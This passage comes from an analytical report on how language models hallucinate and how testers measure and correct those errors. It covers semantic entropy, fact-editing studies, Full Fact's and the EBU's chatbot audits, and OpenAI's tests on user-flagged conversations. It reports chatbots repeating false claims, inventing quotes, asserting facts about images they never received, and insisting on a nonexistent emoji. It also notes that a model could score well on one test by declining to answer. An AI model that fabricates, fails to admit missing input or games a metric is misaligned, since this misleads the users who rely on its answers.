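| Missed, with answer-only labels | 34% | 36% |
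| Missed, with "I don't know" allowed in the labelling | 50% | 36% |
| Corrected, with answer-only labels | 4% | 30% |
| Corrected, with "I don't know" allowed in the labelling | 2% | 30% |

The correction rates are shares of the errors that a method flagged. These methods missed about a third of the wording-dependent errors, so they corrected only about a fifth of the total. The difference between 30% and 4% is still large compared with the variation between methods. The detection results are much less certain, because the share of errors missed varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 25 to 34 percentage points.

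The detectors gave their highest hallucination scores to questions in the "expressed uncertainty" group, and Kim and colleagues conclude that such methods mostly detect expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination. The labels don't fully support this conclusion, because the detectors scored the answer to the original question, while a question went into the group if the model said "I don't know" under any of the conditions. The flagged answer may therefore have been confident and false, in which case the detector was correct to flag it.

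Only methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of the persistent errors they flagged, about 20%. The team therefore advises researchers to try rewording a question before they add a search system, and notes that few papers do. This advice is sensible for diagnosis because rewording takes little effort, but it is less useful as a repair because the person asking doesn't know which wording gives the right answer.

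### Semantic entropy

A simpler check is to ask the question several times in the same words and measure how much the answers disagree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do this by meaning rather than by wording. A second model groups answers that imply each other, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same answer. In its simplest form, semantic entropy is

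H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers mean the same thing, there is one group with a share of 1, and H = −1 · log₂ 1 = 0. If they split 4–3–3, then

H = −0.4 · log₂ 0.4 − 2 · (0.3 · log₂ 0.3) ≈ 0.53 + 1.04 = 1.57 bits

which is close to the maximum for three groups, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58. A developer can set a threshold and have the assistant withhold any answer whose entropy exceeds it.

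| Ten sampled answers | Entropy | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia: Canberra ten times | 0 | A right answer passes |
| Capital of Australia: Sydney 4, Melbourne 3, Perth 3 | 1.57 | A wrong answer is caught |
| Capital of Australia: Sydney ten times | 0 | A wrong answer passes |
| Name a river in France: Seine 4, Loire 3, Rhône 3 | 1.57 | Right answers cause a false alarm |

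The third row is the serious failure, because the entropy depends only on how the answers are distributed and can't distinguish a fact from a mistake that the model repeats every time. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, recommends the method as a safety check and treats answers as more trustworthy when the samples agree. That is reasonable on average, and the method needs no retraining. But if a model had learned an outdated dose from hundreds of old documents, it would probably give that dose in every sample, and the check wouldn't flag it.

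Sampling from several wordings would catch some of these errors. If a model always outputs "Sydney" for one wording and "Canberra" for another, the entropy of its answers is 0 for each wording but 1 bit for an equal mixture of the two. Sampling would still miss the error if the model always outputs "Sydney" for every wording.

Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect a subset of hallucinations, which they call *confabulations*: answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also uses the word for answers that conflict between samples. Kim and colleagues instead use "confabulation" for persistent errors, and call wording-dependent ones "semantic illusions", after a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two", though they know it was Noah.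 Yarin Gal is an author of both the 2024 paper and the 2026 one, so readers can't tell from the research group which meaning applies.

A claim that a method "detects confabulations" could therefore refer to errors that change from one sample to the next or to errors that no rewording removes. Some errors fit both descriptions. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, all wrong. If no wording of the question produced the right date, this would be a confabulation in both senses, and semantic entropy would detect it.

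### Counting letters

Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten separate trials it answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made similar mistakes, with answers as high as 7.

The model receives the word "DEEPSEEK" as tokens, for example "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", each represented by a number. To count letters, it must have learned from other text how each token is spelled. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got the question right by first writing the word out one letter at a time, which makes each letter a separate token and counting much easier.

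The best-known example is the number of r's in "strawberry". In 2024, many chatbots answered two instead of three. When newer models got it right, some users suspected that developers had trained them on that particular question. This is unproven, and a correct answer isn't enough to confirm it, because a model could also have read the answer on one of the many web pages about the mistake or learned to spell words out before counting.

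Less famous variants can help show whether a model has memorised an answer or can count letters. "Strawberrry", with an extra r, has four r's, so a model that has only memorised "three" will get it wrong. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, users posted replies in which it counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two. It may have carried the number over from "strawberry", but it could just as well have miscounted. A better test would compare the famous word with many unfamiliar words of similar length. If a model got "strawberry" right in 20 out of 20 runs but only 14 out of 20 new words, whatever fixed the "strawberry" answer would not have fixed letter counting in general. A model that spells the word out or runs a short program can use the same procedure on new words.

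### The seahorse emoji

Tokens cause trouble in letter counting when the model reads a word, but with the seahorse emoji the trouble comes when the model writes its answer. Unicode, the standard that gives every character and emoji a number, has no seahorse. A formal proposal for one was rejected in 2018, according to *llms and the seahorse emoji*. GPT-5, Claude and other models nevertheless answered in 2025 that the emoji exists. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* describes a reply in which GPT-5 offered a unicorn, took it back, questioned its answer at length, and then gave the unicorn again as its "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER".

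The model makes two mistakes here. It treats the seahorse emoji as real, and it produces a different emoji. Theia Vogel, who analysed the behaviour, suggests two possible reasons for the first mistake. Many people also misremember there being a seahorse emoji, so the training text may contain their claims that it exists. Or the model may generalise from all the other sea creatures that do have emojis, as a person might.

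*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation of the second mistake. To write "hello", a model builds a list of numbers that resembles the one stored for the token "hello". Its last step compares this list with the stored list for every token and favours the closest match. For the seahorse, the model combines the concepts "seahorse" and "emoji", but no stored list matches the combination, so the closest match is some other emoji, such as a fish or a horse. Once that emoji is in the text, the model can detect that it is wrong. It then tries again, but there is still no matching token, so it can repeat the mistake many times.

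Vogel's evidence comes from a *logit lens*, which converts the numbers in a model's middle layers into the tokens the model would produce if it stopped there. In an open Llama model, the lens showed "sea", "horse" and the beginning of an emoji before the last layers produced an emoji that exists. This supports the explanation, but less strongly than an intervention would, because Vogel read the internal numbers without changing them. It also doesn't explain the false belief that a seahorse emoji exists.

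heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Gemini and Meta AI already answered correctly in 2025 that there is no such emoji. Gemini's answer also included the facts that AI models hallucinate the emoji and that people were discussing this on TikTok and Reddit. It may have come from publicity about the mistake, through training or a web search, rather than from any general improvement. As with "strawberry", claims that a laboratory patched this example are unproven.

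For newer models, there are a few informal runs by Opper, a company that had several models debate the question and vote.

| Run | Result |
|---|---|
| Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 said no, but GPT-5 insisted that the emoji was official |
| Another run of the same question, also by Opper | All six models ended on no |
| Opper's *Is there such thing as a seahorse emoji?* | Five said no, but Kimi K2.5 said yes and gave a Unicode number for it |

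In the last run, another model, Sonar Pro, objected that Kimi's number belonged to the flamingo, when it belongs to the seal. Sonar Pro's verdict was right, but its reason was a new error, which a tester who counted only votes would miss. The newer GPT and Claude models do seem to have stopped making the original error, but these runs are weak evidence of that because the models could read each other's answers, at least one cited web searches, and each run happened only once.

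To find out whether models have improved on the whole class, testers have to ask about less famous things that don't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) does this with invented terms and entities. Its six main models gave a hallucinated answer 33.4% of the time when asked what such a thing means, but only 16.2% when asked whether it exists. The first question takes the thing's existence for granted, so the two aren't paraphrases, but the difference still suggests asking whether something exists before asking for details. A yes would need checking elsewhere, since ChatGPT also said that *Varghese* was real.

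The models in *PhantomBench* also differed widely. Gemma 3 hallucinated 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3%. Part of Llama's advantage may be general caution, because the models that most often declined questions about invented things also tended to decline more questions about real ones.

### Editing a single fact

Developers can also try to correct one false answer by directly changing the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this called ROME. It finds a layer that helps to connect a subject with a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower with Paris, and changes that layer's parameters so that the model gives a new answer. After such edits, GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 100% of direct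 prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases.

That test only compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model that passes it could still write a third. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested editing methods on questions that models had actually got wrong, and had the edited models write out their answers. The success rate was 38.5%, compared with the roughly 96% that earlier work had reported. One reason for the gap is that many earlier tests fed the model the correct answer token by token and checked whether it predicted each next token, so one wrong token couldn't spoil the rest of the answer. The methods also failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row, which is a small number for a model with many outdated facts.

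Kim and colleagues report a more recent but less specific result. Their outside-knowledge group, which included a published study of knowledge editing and two other works, corrected about 20% of the persistent errors it flagged. This is an average for the group, so it doesn't show how well editing worked on its own.

An edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. If a developer edits a model to say that the British prime minister is Andy Burnham instead of Keir Starmer, the model should also say that Starmer is the previous prime minister. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *MQuAKE* with questions that require chaining several facts. Before editing, the model GPT-J answered about 43% of them correctly. When it answered without written reasoning after edits that should have changed the answers, it gave the new answer less than 10% of the time with every editing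 method tested. The edited models could usually state the new fact, so a test of that fact alone would have missed most of the failures.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found the same weakness in a set of 5,000 edits. For example, a model that learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also conclude that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother, but edited models often failed to make such connections. The best results came from simply putting the new fact in the prompt and leaving the model's parameters unchanged. The model can use the fact for related questions, but only while it remains in the input.

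## Full Fact's trial: asking chatbots again after a correction is published

An assistant with web search can add a new fact to its prompt by finding an article that contains it. In February 2026, reporters at Full Fact began testing how well this works with their own articles. Shortly before publishing a fact check, they asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim, of the kind a reader might ask. They asked the same question again after publication.

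In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors. Chatbots made 33 of them before Full Fact published its correction and six afterwards, and five of those six repeated an earlier error. Most of the claims were about pictures or videos. For instance, Grok said that a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv under Iranian missile attack.

### Corrected, unchanged, or wrong in a new way

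| Subject of the question | Before the fact check | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A fake picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro called it real | All three corrected themselves |
| An AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II Moon mission | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro called it real | Grok corrected itself, but both Gemini models repeated the error |
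| Whether Keir Starmer had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK | Grok correctly said no, but invented a remark by Mamdani that the UK had "lost its moral compass" | Grok dropped the remark, but said that Mamdani was not the mayor |

A tester who looked only for the invented remark would count Grok's second answer as a success. Mamdani took office in January 2026, so Grok may have drawn on training text from before then.

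Some errors went the other way, with a model dismissing something real. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and repeated this after the fact check.

Many entries on the list cover more than one model. Counting each model's wrong answers separately gives these totals:

| Model | Wrong answers listed before publication | Wrong answers listed afterwards |
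|---|---|---|
| Grok | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 7 |

Full Fact describes about ten wrong answers that became right and six that stayed wrong. It gives no later result for the rest, so the fall from 60 to 7 doesn't mean that the articles corrected nearly 90% of the errors.

The account also leaves out how many questions each model received, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. If the reporters put 40 claims to each of the five models, 60 wrong answers would be 30% of the 200 responses. If they put 100 claims to each, 60 wrong answers would be 12% of 500. Grok made by far the most errors, but that shows it was the least accurate model only if all five received roughly the same questions.

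### Search can correct an answer without repairing the model

A new article can affect an answer only if the system runs a search, the search returns the article, and the model relies on it over other pages and its training. Another Gemini model used the fact check and answered correctly about the Artemis image. The two that repeated the error may not have searched, may have searched in different words, or may have found the article but given more weight to something else.

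A small charity's article has to compete with those of much larger outlets. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a study by the British think tank IPPR of 100 news queries. On average, 34% of each AI tool's links to journalism went to a single news brand. IPPR also noted that the cited sources "can change overnight", so an assistant may find a correction one day and miss it the next.

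Search can also introduce falsehoods. When the reporters asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, one Gemini model gave the correct answer that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

A chatbot can give a poor answer even when it has a good article to draw on. ChatEurope (2026), a project by European media organisations, runs a chatbot that is supposed to answer only from its partners' articles. Its team found that loading the articles into the system was easier than making the model rely on them instead of its general knowledge. The fastest model left out details, so the team switched to a slower and more capable one. Vague questions were also more likely to bring up articles from the wrong period, which can lead to outdated answers.

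The choice of evidence seems to matter a great deal. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that leading models judged claims poorly even with web search and advanced reasoning, but did better when researchers gave them selected, high-quality evidence.

Several corrected answers in the British trial cited the new fact checks, which is good evidence that they came from search. Corrected answers without a citation could reflect ordinary variation between responses, since Full Fact doesn't report asking the same question repeatedly. Full Fact also used ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 without specifying exact versions, so a developer could have changed the model before the question was asked again.

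A chatbot that finds a correction through search can give the right answer without any change to the underlying model. The error can return when search is off, when the user's wording leads to other pages, or when a different question depends on the same fact. A tester can check for this by asking again with search disabled. If the old answer comes back, the published article corrected only the reply made with search.

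That may be all a user needs for a fake picture that circulates for two weeks. Retraining a model for every such picture would be slow, and search is a better way to supply facts that change every day. The more serious weakness is that people are likely to ask about a claim while it is spreading, before a fact-checker has published anything.

### Which of the companies' objections weaken the findings?

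OpenAI said that Full Fact had not tested the normal ChatGPT experience because it had used an application programming interface (API), which lets developers connect their own software to a model. OpenAI also objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that the API wasn't representative. X did not respond.

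The objection about links is the strongest. Of the 33 entries from before publication, 27 concern an image or a video. If a model couldn't open the post, its answer isn't evidence of whether it can recognise a fake. Two replies look like guesses about a picture the models never received. Asked about an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro called it "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT called it "the East Lancs car boot sale". These are still serious errors, since users do paste links and a model that can't see a picture should say so. But the mistake is failing to admit that input is missing, as with o3's answers about images that nobody had attached.

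Google's point about old models is partly right, because the two Gemini 2.5 models gave 21 of the 28 wrong Gemini answers listed before publication. But Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the other seven, and two of the four wrong answers that Gemini models repeated afterwards.

Google added that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". This is weak evidence, because Google ran the retest after the fact checks had appeared, and Gemini could have found them. The retest can't show what answers users of the website would have got before then.

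It is harder to judge how much the API matters. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports the same dispute over an audit of election answers by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active through the API. The auditors replied that they had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the web and found them comparable. That comparison was an internal study of a different model, so it only slightly strengthens the case for Full Fact's method.

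### Outdated facts in the broadcasters' study

The EBU and the BBC avoided the API problem by testing the free consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the participating broadcasters asked each assistant the same 30 questions, starting a new chat each time. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's sources where possible. In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which assistant had written them.

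Significant problems appeared in 45% of answers, and 81% had a problem of some kind. Gemini accounts for much of the 45%, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three. Counting only accuracy problems, the four were much closer, at 18% to 22%.

Outdated information was one of the most common faults. ChatGPT still named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor, and Copilot cited a 2006 BBC article to support a claim that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way. Copilot also named Francis as pope in an answer that gave the date of his death, so searching again wouldn't necessarily have helped. Some other outdated answers cited up-to-date sources but misreported them.

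Assistants had particular trouble with developing stories. Not counting sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A death toll rises for weeks and early figures stay online, so an assistant can easily combine reports from different days.

Chris Morris of Full Fact wants models to check live, authoritative sources for facts that change over time, according to TRT Haber. Voting rules are an obvious case because official sources exist, but in October 2026 the election auditors found outdated or inaccurate information in 13.9% of answers about how to vote. In one example NPR saw, Claude gave Michigan registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

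The BBC had run an earlier round in December 2024, and the EBU report compares it with the BBC's part of the new study.

| BBC answers with a significant problem | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

If the answers are independent, chance can't plausibly explain the overall fall of 14 percentage points. A fall as large as the one in accuracy problems would happen by chance about one time in ten. The first round used paid versions of at least some assistants and the second used free ones, which could hide some improvement. But the organisers had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably contained less breaking news and was easier. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds and showed no improvement in accuracy.

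The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and it doesn't appear to have published a new round since. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish replication with similar results, which supports the finding that the problem isn't confined to one language but can't show whether the assistants in the original study have improved.

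### NewsGuard's repeated audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has audited chatbots regularly since 2024. Its *AI False Claims Monitor* describes the method. Analysts take ten false claims that are spreading online and write three prompts for each: a neutral question about the claim, a prompt worded as if the claim were true, and a prompt meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation. They classify each of the 30 replies as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A reply that repeats the claim and only adds a warning to be cautious counts as misinformation, so the misinformation rate includes some hedged answers.

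Two of the three prompts push the chatbot towards the falsehood, so the results don't show how often an ordinary question gets a false answer. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the design by pointing out that some users have an agenda. That is a good reason to include such prompts, but separate rates for the neutral prompts would be easier to compare with other studies.

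MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* reports that 90 of 300 replies in the first audit contained misinformation, 88 were non-responses and 122 debunked the claim. The EBU report notes that non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, while NewsGuard found that the rate of false information nearly doubled. If the same share of answers were false, answering every prompt instead of 69% would increase false replies by only about 45% (100/69 ≈ 1.45). So either the answers became less accurate, or the chatbots had been declining the prompts they were most likely to get wrong.

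The August 2025 audit was the first to name individual chatbots. The Decoder reports misinformation rates of 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini and 40% for ChatGPT, or 3, 5 and 12 of the 30 replies from each. The two-reply gap between Claude and Gemini is weak evidence of a real difference, particularly because each claim was used in three prompts.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for 11 chatbots at more than 28% in January 2026, close to the 30% in the first audit. The similar rates don't show that the chatbots' performance was unchanged, because both the claims and the models had changed, and the chatbots in the first audit had declined to answer far more often. In May, NewsGuard again tested the same 11 products on ten false claims.

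NewsGuard saw the same before-and-after pattern as Full Fact. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, a video probably altered with AI made a baseless accusation against a Texas candidate. Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot repeated the accusation, then cited fact-checkers once the video had been widely debunked, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*. Microsoft said that reliable information had been lacking at first, which explains why Copilot couldn't refute the claim but not why it repeated it.

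Chatbots did better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which used 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The narratives first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NPR published the test at the end of August, so fact-checkers had months to debunk some of them. Full Fact asked its initial questions before its own correction existed, which is probably a harder test.

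### When the questions and the models both change

Error rates depend heavily on how an audit is done, as two audits of chatbots' election answers in autumn 2026 show. One, described by NPR, found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers. The other, by the start-up Forum AI, found at least one factual error in nearly 40%, according to UA.News. The audits used different questions and sets of chatbots, and probably different standards for what counts as an error. If they had been published in different years, readers could have mistaken the difference between them for a change in the chatbots' accuracy.

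A series of audits by one organisation avoids some of this, but new questions can still hide a change in the models. Suppose chatbots repeat 30% of the false claims in a January audit and 30% of a new set in May. If testers run both versions on May's claims on the same day and January's version repeats 40%, the newer version is ten percentage points better on those claims, and the audits missed the improvement because May's claims were harder. Both versions must have access to the same web, because articles published since January would help either of them.

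Without such a comparison, a series can still show that a kind of failure remains common. According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard concluded that models "continue to fail in the same areas they did a year ago", including breaking news and subjects on which only unreliable sites offer information. The same types of error recurred, but this doesn't show that any chatbot repeated a particular false claim from the year before.

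Full Fact's newer benchmark, which put the same 22 questions to chatbots every day, is better suited to following individual errors. But the correct answer to a question can change. Keir Starmer was the British prime minister until July 2026, so a model that kept naming him after that would become wrong without having changed. Testers have to update the answer key and record the date of every reply. They also need to know which model version produced each reply. The API usually lets them specify the version, but consumer apps often don't.

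## OpenAI's tests on conversations users flagged: does the next model repeat the error

For several of its 2026 releases, OpenAI has tested the new model on ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It removes personal details, has the new model answer in place of the earlier one, and checks the new answer for errors.

The new model's answer can avoid the old error and still be wrong. Suppose a user asked which day a museum closes. The old model answered "Monday", and the user flagged this because the museum closes on Tuesdays.

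| New model's answer | Contains an error | Repeats the flagged error |
|---|---|---|
| "It closes on Mondays" | Yes | Yes |
| "It closes on Wednesdays" | Yes | No |
| "I can't confirm the closing day" | No | No |
| "It closes on Tuesdays" | No | No |

Early versions of the test had one measure, which covered factual errors of any kind. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI added the measure in the last column, which comes closest to showing whether an error returns. Neither measure distinguishes the third answer from the fourth, so a model could do well on both by declining to answer.

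Flagged conversations are a biased sample of errors, because users report only the errors they notice. Someone who asks for a stranger's birthday usually can't tell that the date is invented, so the test probably misses many of the errors most likely to mislead people. The prompts are also unusually difficult, and OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra card that error rates on them should be much higher than in normal use.

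### Who checks the answers

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the grader, another language model with web access, checks each answer for factual errors. OpenAI reports error rates by claim and by response.

The best evidence about the grader's quality comes from the GPT-5 card of August 2025, which describes a similar grader for ordinary conversations. OpenAI had people independently assess claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI judged the disagreements itself, and checking extracted claims can't reveal false claims the grader didn't extract.

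If a grader makes the same kinds of mistake on both models, their error rates will usually look closer than they are. Suppose 5% of the old model's claims are false and 3.85% of the new one's, a fall of 23%. A grader that catches 80% of false claims but also marks 2% of true ones as false would report rates of 5.9% and 5.0%, a fall of only 15%.

### Results from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra

The series begins with OpenAI's March 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.4*. Those results aren't in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which has no section on hallucinations. Later results come from system cards, including OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the versions released in August. The figure for GPT-5.5 Instant comes from Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a catalogue of published claims.

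| New model | Compared with | Result on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false, answers 18% less likely to contain an error |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claims "23% more likely to be factually correct", answers with an error 3% less often |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors, flagged errors repeated significantly less often |
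| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates roughly 60% lower |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates roughly 30% lower |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors, flagged errors repeated significantly less often |

The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol differ largely because OpenAI used different baselines. One was GPT-5.5, a reasoning model, and the other was GPT-5.5 Instant, which answers with little reasoning and is probably easier to beat. The 60% therefore doesn't mean Sol improved by that much between its first version and the August one.

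Sol's first result also shows why the second measure is useful. In an invented example, GPT-5.5 answers 100 flagged prompts and makes errors in 40 of its answers, 25 of which repeat the flagged error. Sol makes errors in 38 answers, but only 12 repeat the flagged error. Sol has then avoided many old mistakes while making nearly as many overall. OpenAI's wording fits this pattern.

Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to publish a comparable test on user-reported errors. Anthropic's system cards report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on fixed sets of difficult questions, mostly in comparison with other Claude models. Google reports scores on benchmarks such as SimpleQA Verified, a corrected selection of SimpleQA questions. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on any company's models, but they can't rerun OpenAI's test because the conversations are private. However, benchmark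 scores don't show whether the errors users reported have returned.

### Errors on ordinary conversations rose and then fell

OpenAI also tested models on prompts that represent normal use and found that the reasoning version of GPT-5 had a 65% lower rate of false claims than o3 and 78% fewer answers with a major error.

The next release seems to have been worse. The news site Aigazine gives these figures from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2:

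| Reasoning model | False claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

This is a second-hand account, so I would trust the direction of the changes more than the exact numbers. The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. GPT-5.2's rate of false claims was 47% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 27% lower than GPT-5's, because the rate had risen between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

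The evidence from ordinary conversations is less favourable to GPT-5.5 than the flagged test is. OpenAI's monitor found fabricated facts more often in GPT-5.5's answers than in GPT-5.4's. The company suspects that removing personal details causes false alarms, and that these may affect the two models differently. For example, if software replaced a real name with another, a true statement about the original person could look invented. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the same problem could affect the flagged conversations.

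### How 23% and 3% can both be right

OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5's claims are 23% more likely to be correct is ambiguous. Taken literally, it can be true only if no more than 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct (1/1.23 ≈ 0.81), because a higher rate would put GPT-5.5 above 100%. It seems more likely that OpenAI meant 23% fewer false claims, which matches its wording for GPT-5.4.

That still leaves the gap between 23% and 3%. OpenAI explains it by saying that GPT-5.5 tends to make more factual claims per answer. The figures below, which assume independent errors, show how that could work:

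| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 10 | 12.5 |
| Share of claims that are false | 5% | 3.85% |
| Average false claims per answer | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Answers with at least one error | 40% | 39% |

The share of false claims falls by 23%, but the share of answers with an error falls by only about 3%. A quarter more claims per answer is enough to cancel nearly all of the improvement for whole answers.

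The gap could also arise without any extra claims if errors cluster in the same answers. Suppose 40 of 100 answers contain two false claims each. If the new model corrects both errors in one answer and one error in each of 16 others, it removes 18 of the 80 false claims, or about 23%, but 39 answers still contain an error.

Which rate matters more depends on how people use the answer. A student reading a broad overview benefits from more claims if a larger share of them are true, but someone who copies a whole answer into a contract needs every claim to be right. GPT-5.5 was hardly an improvement for that person.

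If the test had stayed the same, the releases from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 would together have cut the rate of false claims by nearly half (0.67 × 0.77 ≈ 0.52), but the share of answers with an error by only a fifth (0.82 × 0.97 ≈ 0.80).

### GPT-5.5's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience

GPT-5.5 nevertheless had a poor hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Because that rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, a model can become more accurate and get a worse hallucination rate at the same time, as these invented results show:

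| Out of 100 hard questions | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 38% | 35% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 60% | 80% |

The new model can answer more questions correctly, so a slightly smaller share of its answers is wrong. It also guesses more often instead of saying "I don't know", so its hallucination rate is much higher. OpenAI's claim-level measure resembles the fourth row, because "I don't know" contains no factual claim to check.

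The two tests also use different material. Flagged conversations contain everyday requests, and long answers to them include many easy claims. AA-Omniscience consists of short, difficult questions that the model must answer without search. GPT-5.5 could have improved on everyday requests while remaining too ready to guess on difficult questions. The flagged conversations are more useful for choosing a model for general writing, and AA-Omniscience is more useful when the model needs to admit ignorance about obscure facts.

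### Why an unchanged model seems to improve

A test made of past failures is biased toward showing improvement. Many errors occur only some of the time, so even an unchanged model will answer some of the prompts correctly on the next run.

Suppose a model fails half the time on 10% of prompts and 2% of the time on the other 90%. Testers run 1,000 prompts once, keep the ones that fail, and run the same model on those prompts again.

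| | Hard prompts | Easy prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Wrong on the first run | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| Wrong again on the second run | 25 | 0.4 | 25.4 |

About 43 of the 68 failures, or 63%, have disappeared. This apparent improvement is a *selection effect*, which arises because the testers chose the cases for having failed once. If a new model passes 80% of these prompts, its developer should compare that with 63% rather than zero.

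The remedy is to rerun the old model on the same prompts as a control. OpenAI takes its figures for older models from their latest versions, which suggests that it reruns them. The GPT-5.5 card doesn't explicitly say that OpenAI did this for the flagged conversations, but the result supports that reading. Nearly all the original flagged answers contained an error, so if OpenAI had used those as the baseline, a 3% fall would mean that about 97% of GPT-5.5's answers contained one too.

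An old model's score copied from an earlier report is an inadequate control, because the test may have changed since. On a test of how models handle requests about nonviolent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.837 in OpenAI's March 2026 card and 0.990 in the card seven weeks later. A change in the test is more likely than such a large improvement in an old model. In the August card, OpenAI warns against comparing such scores across cards because graders, datasets and policies change.

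Real conversations aren't a suitable baseline for simulated ones either. When GPT-5.5 answered again in conversations it had originally handled, the rates of various kinds of misbehaviour typically differed from the original rates by a factor of about 1.5. So OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5.

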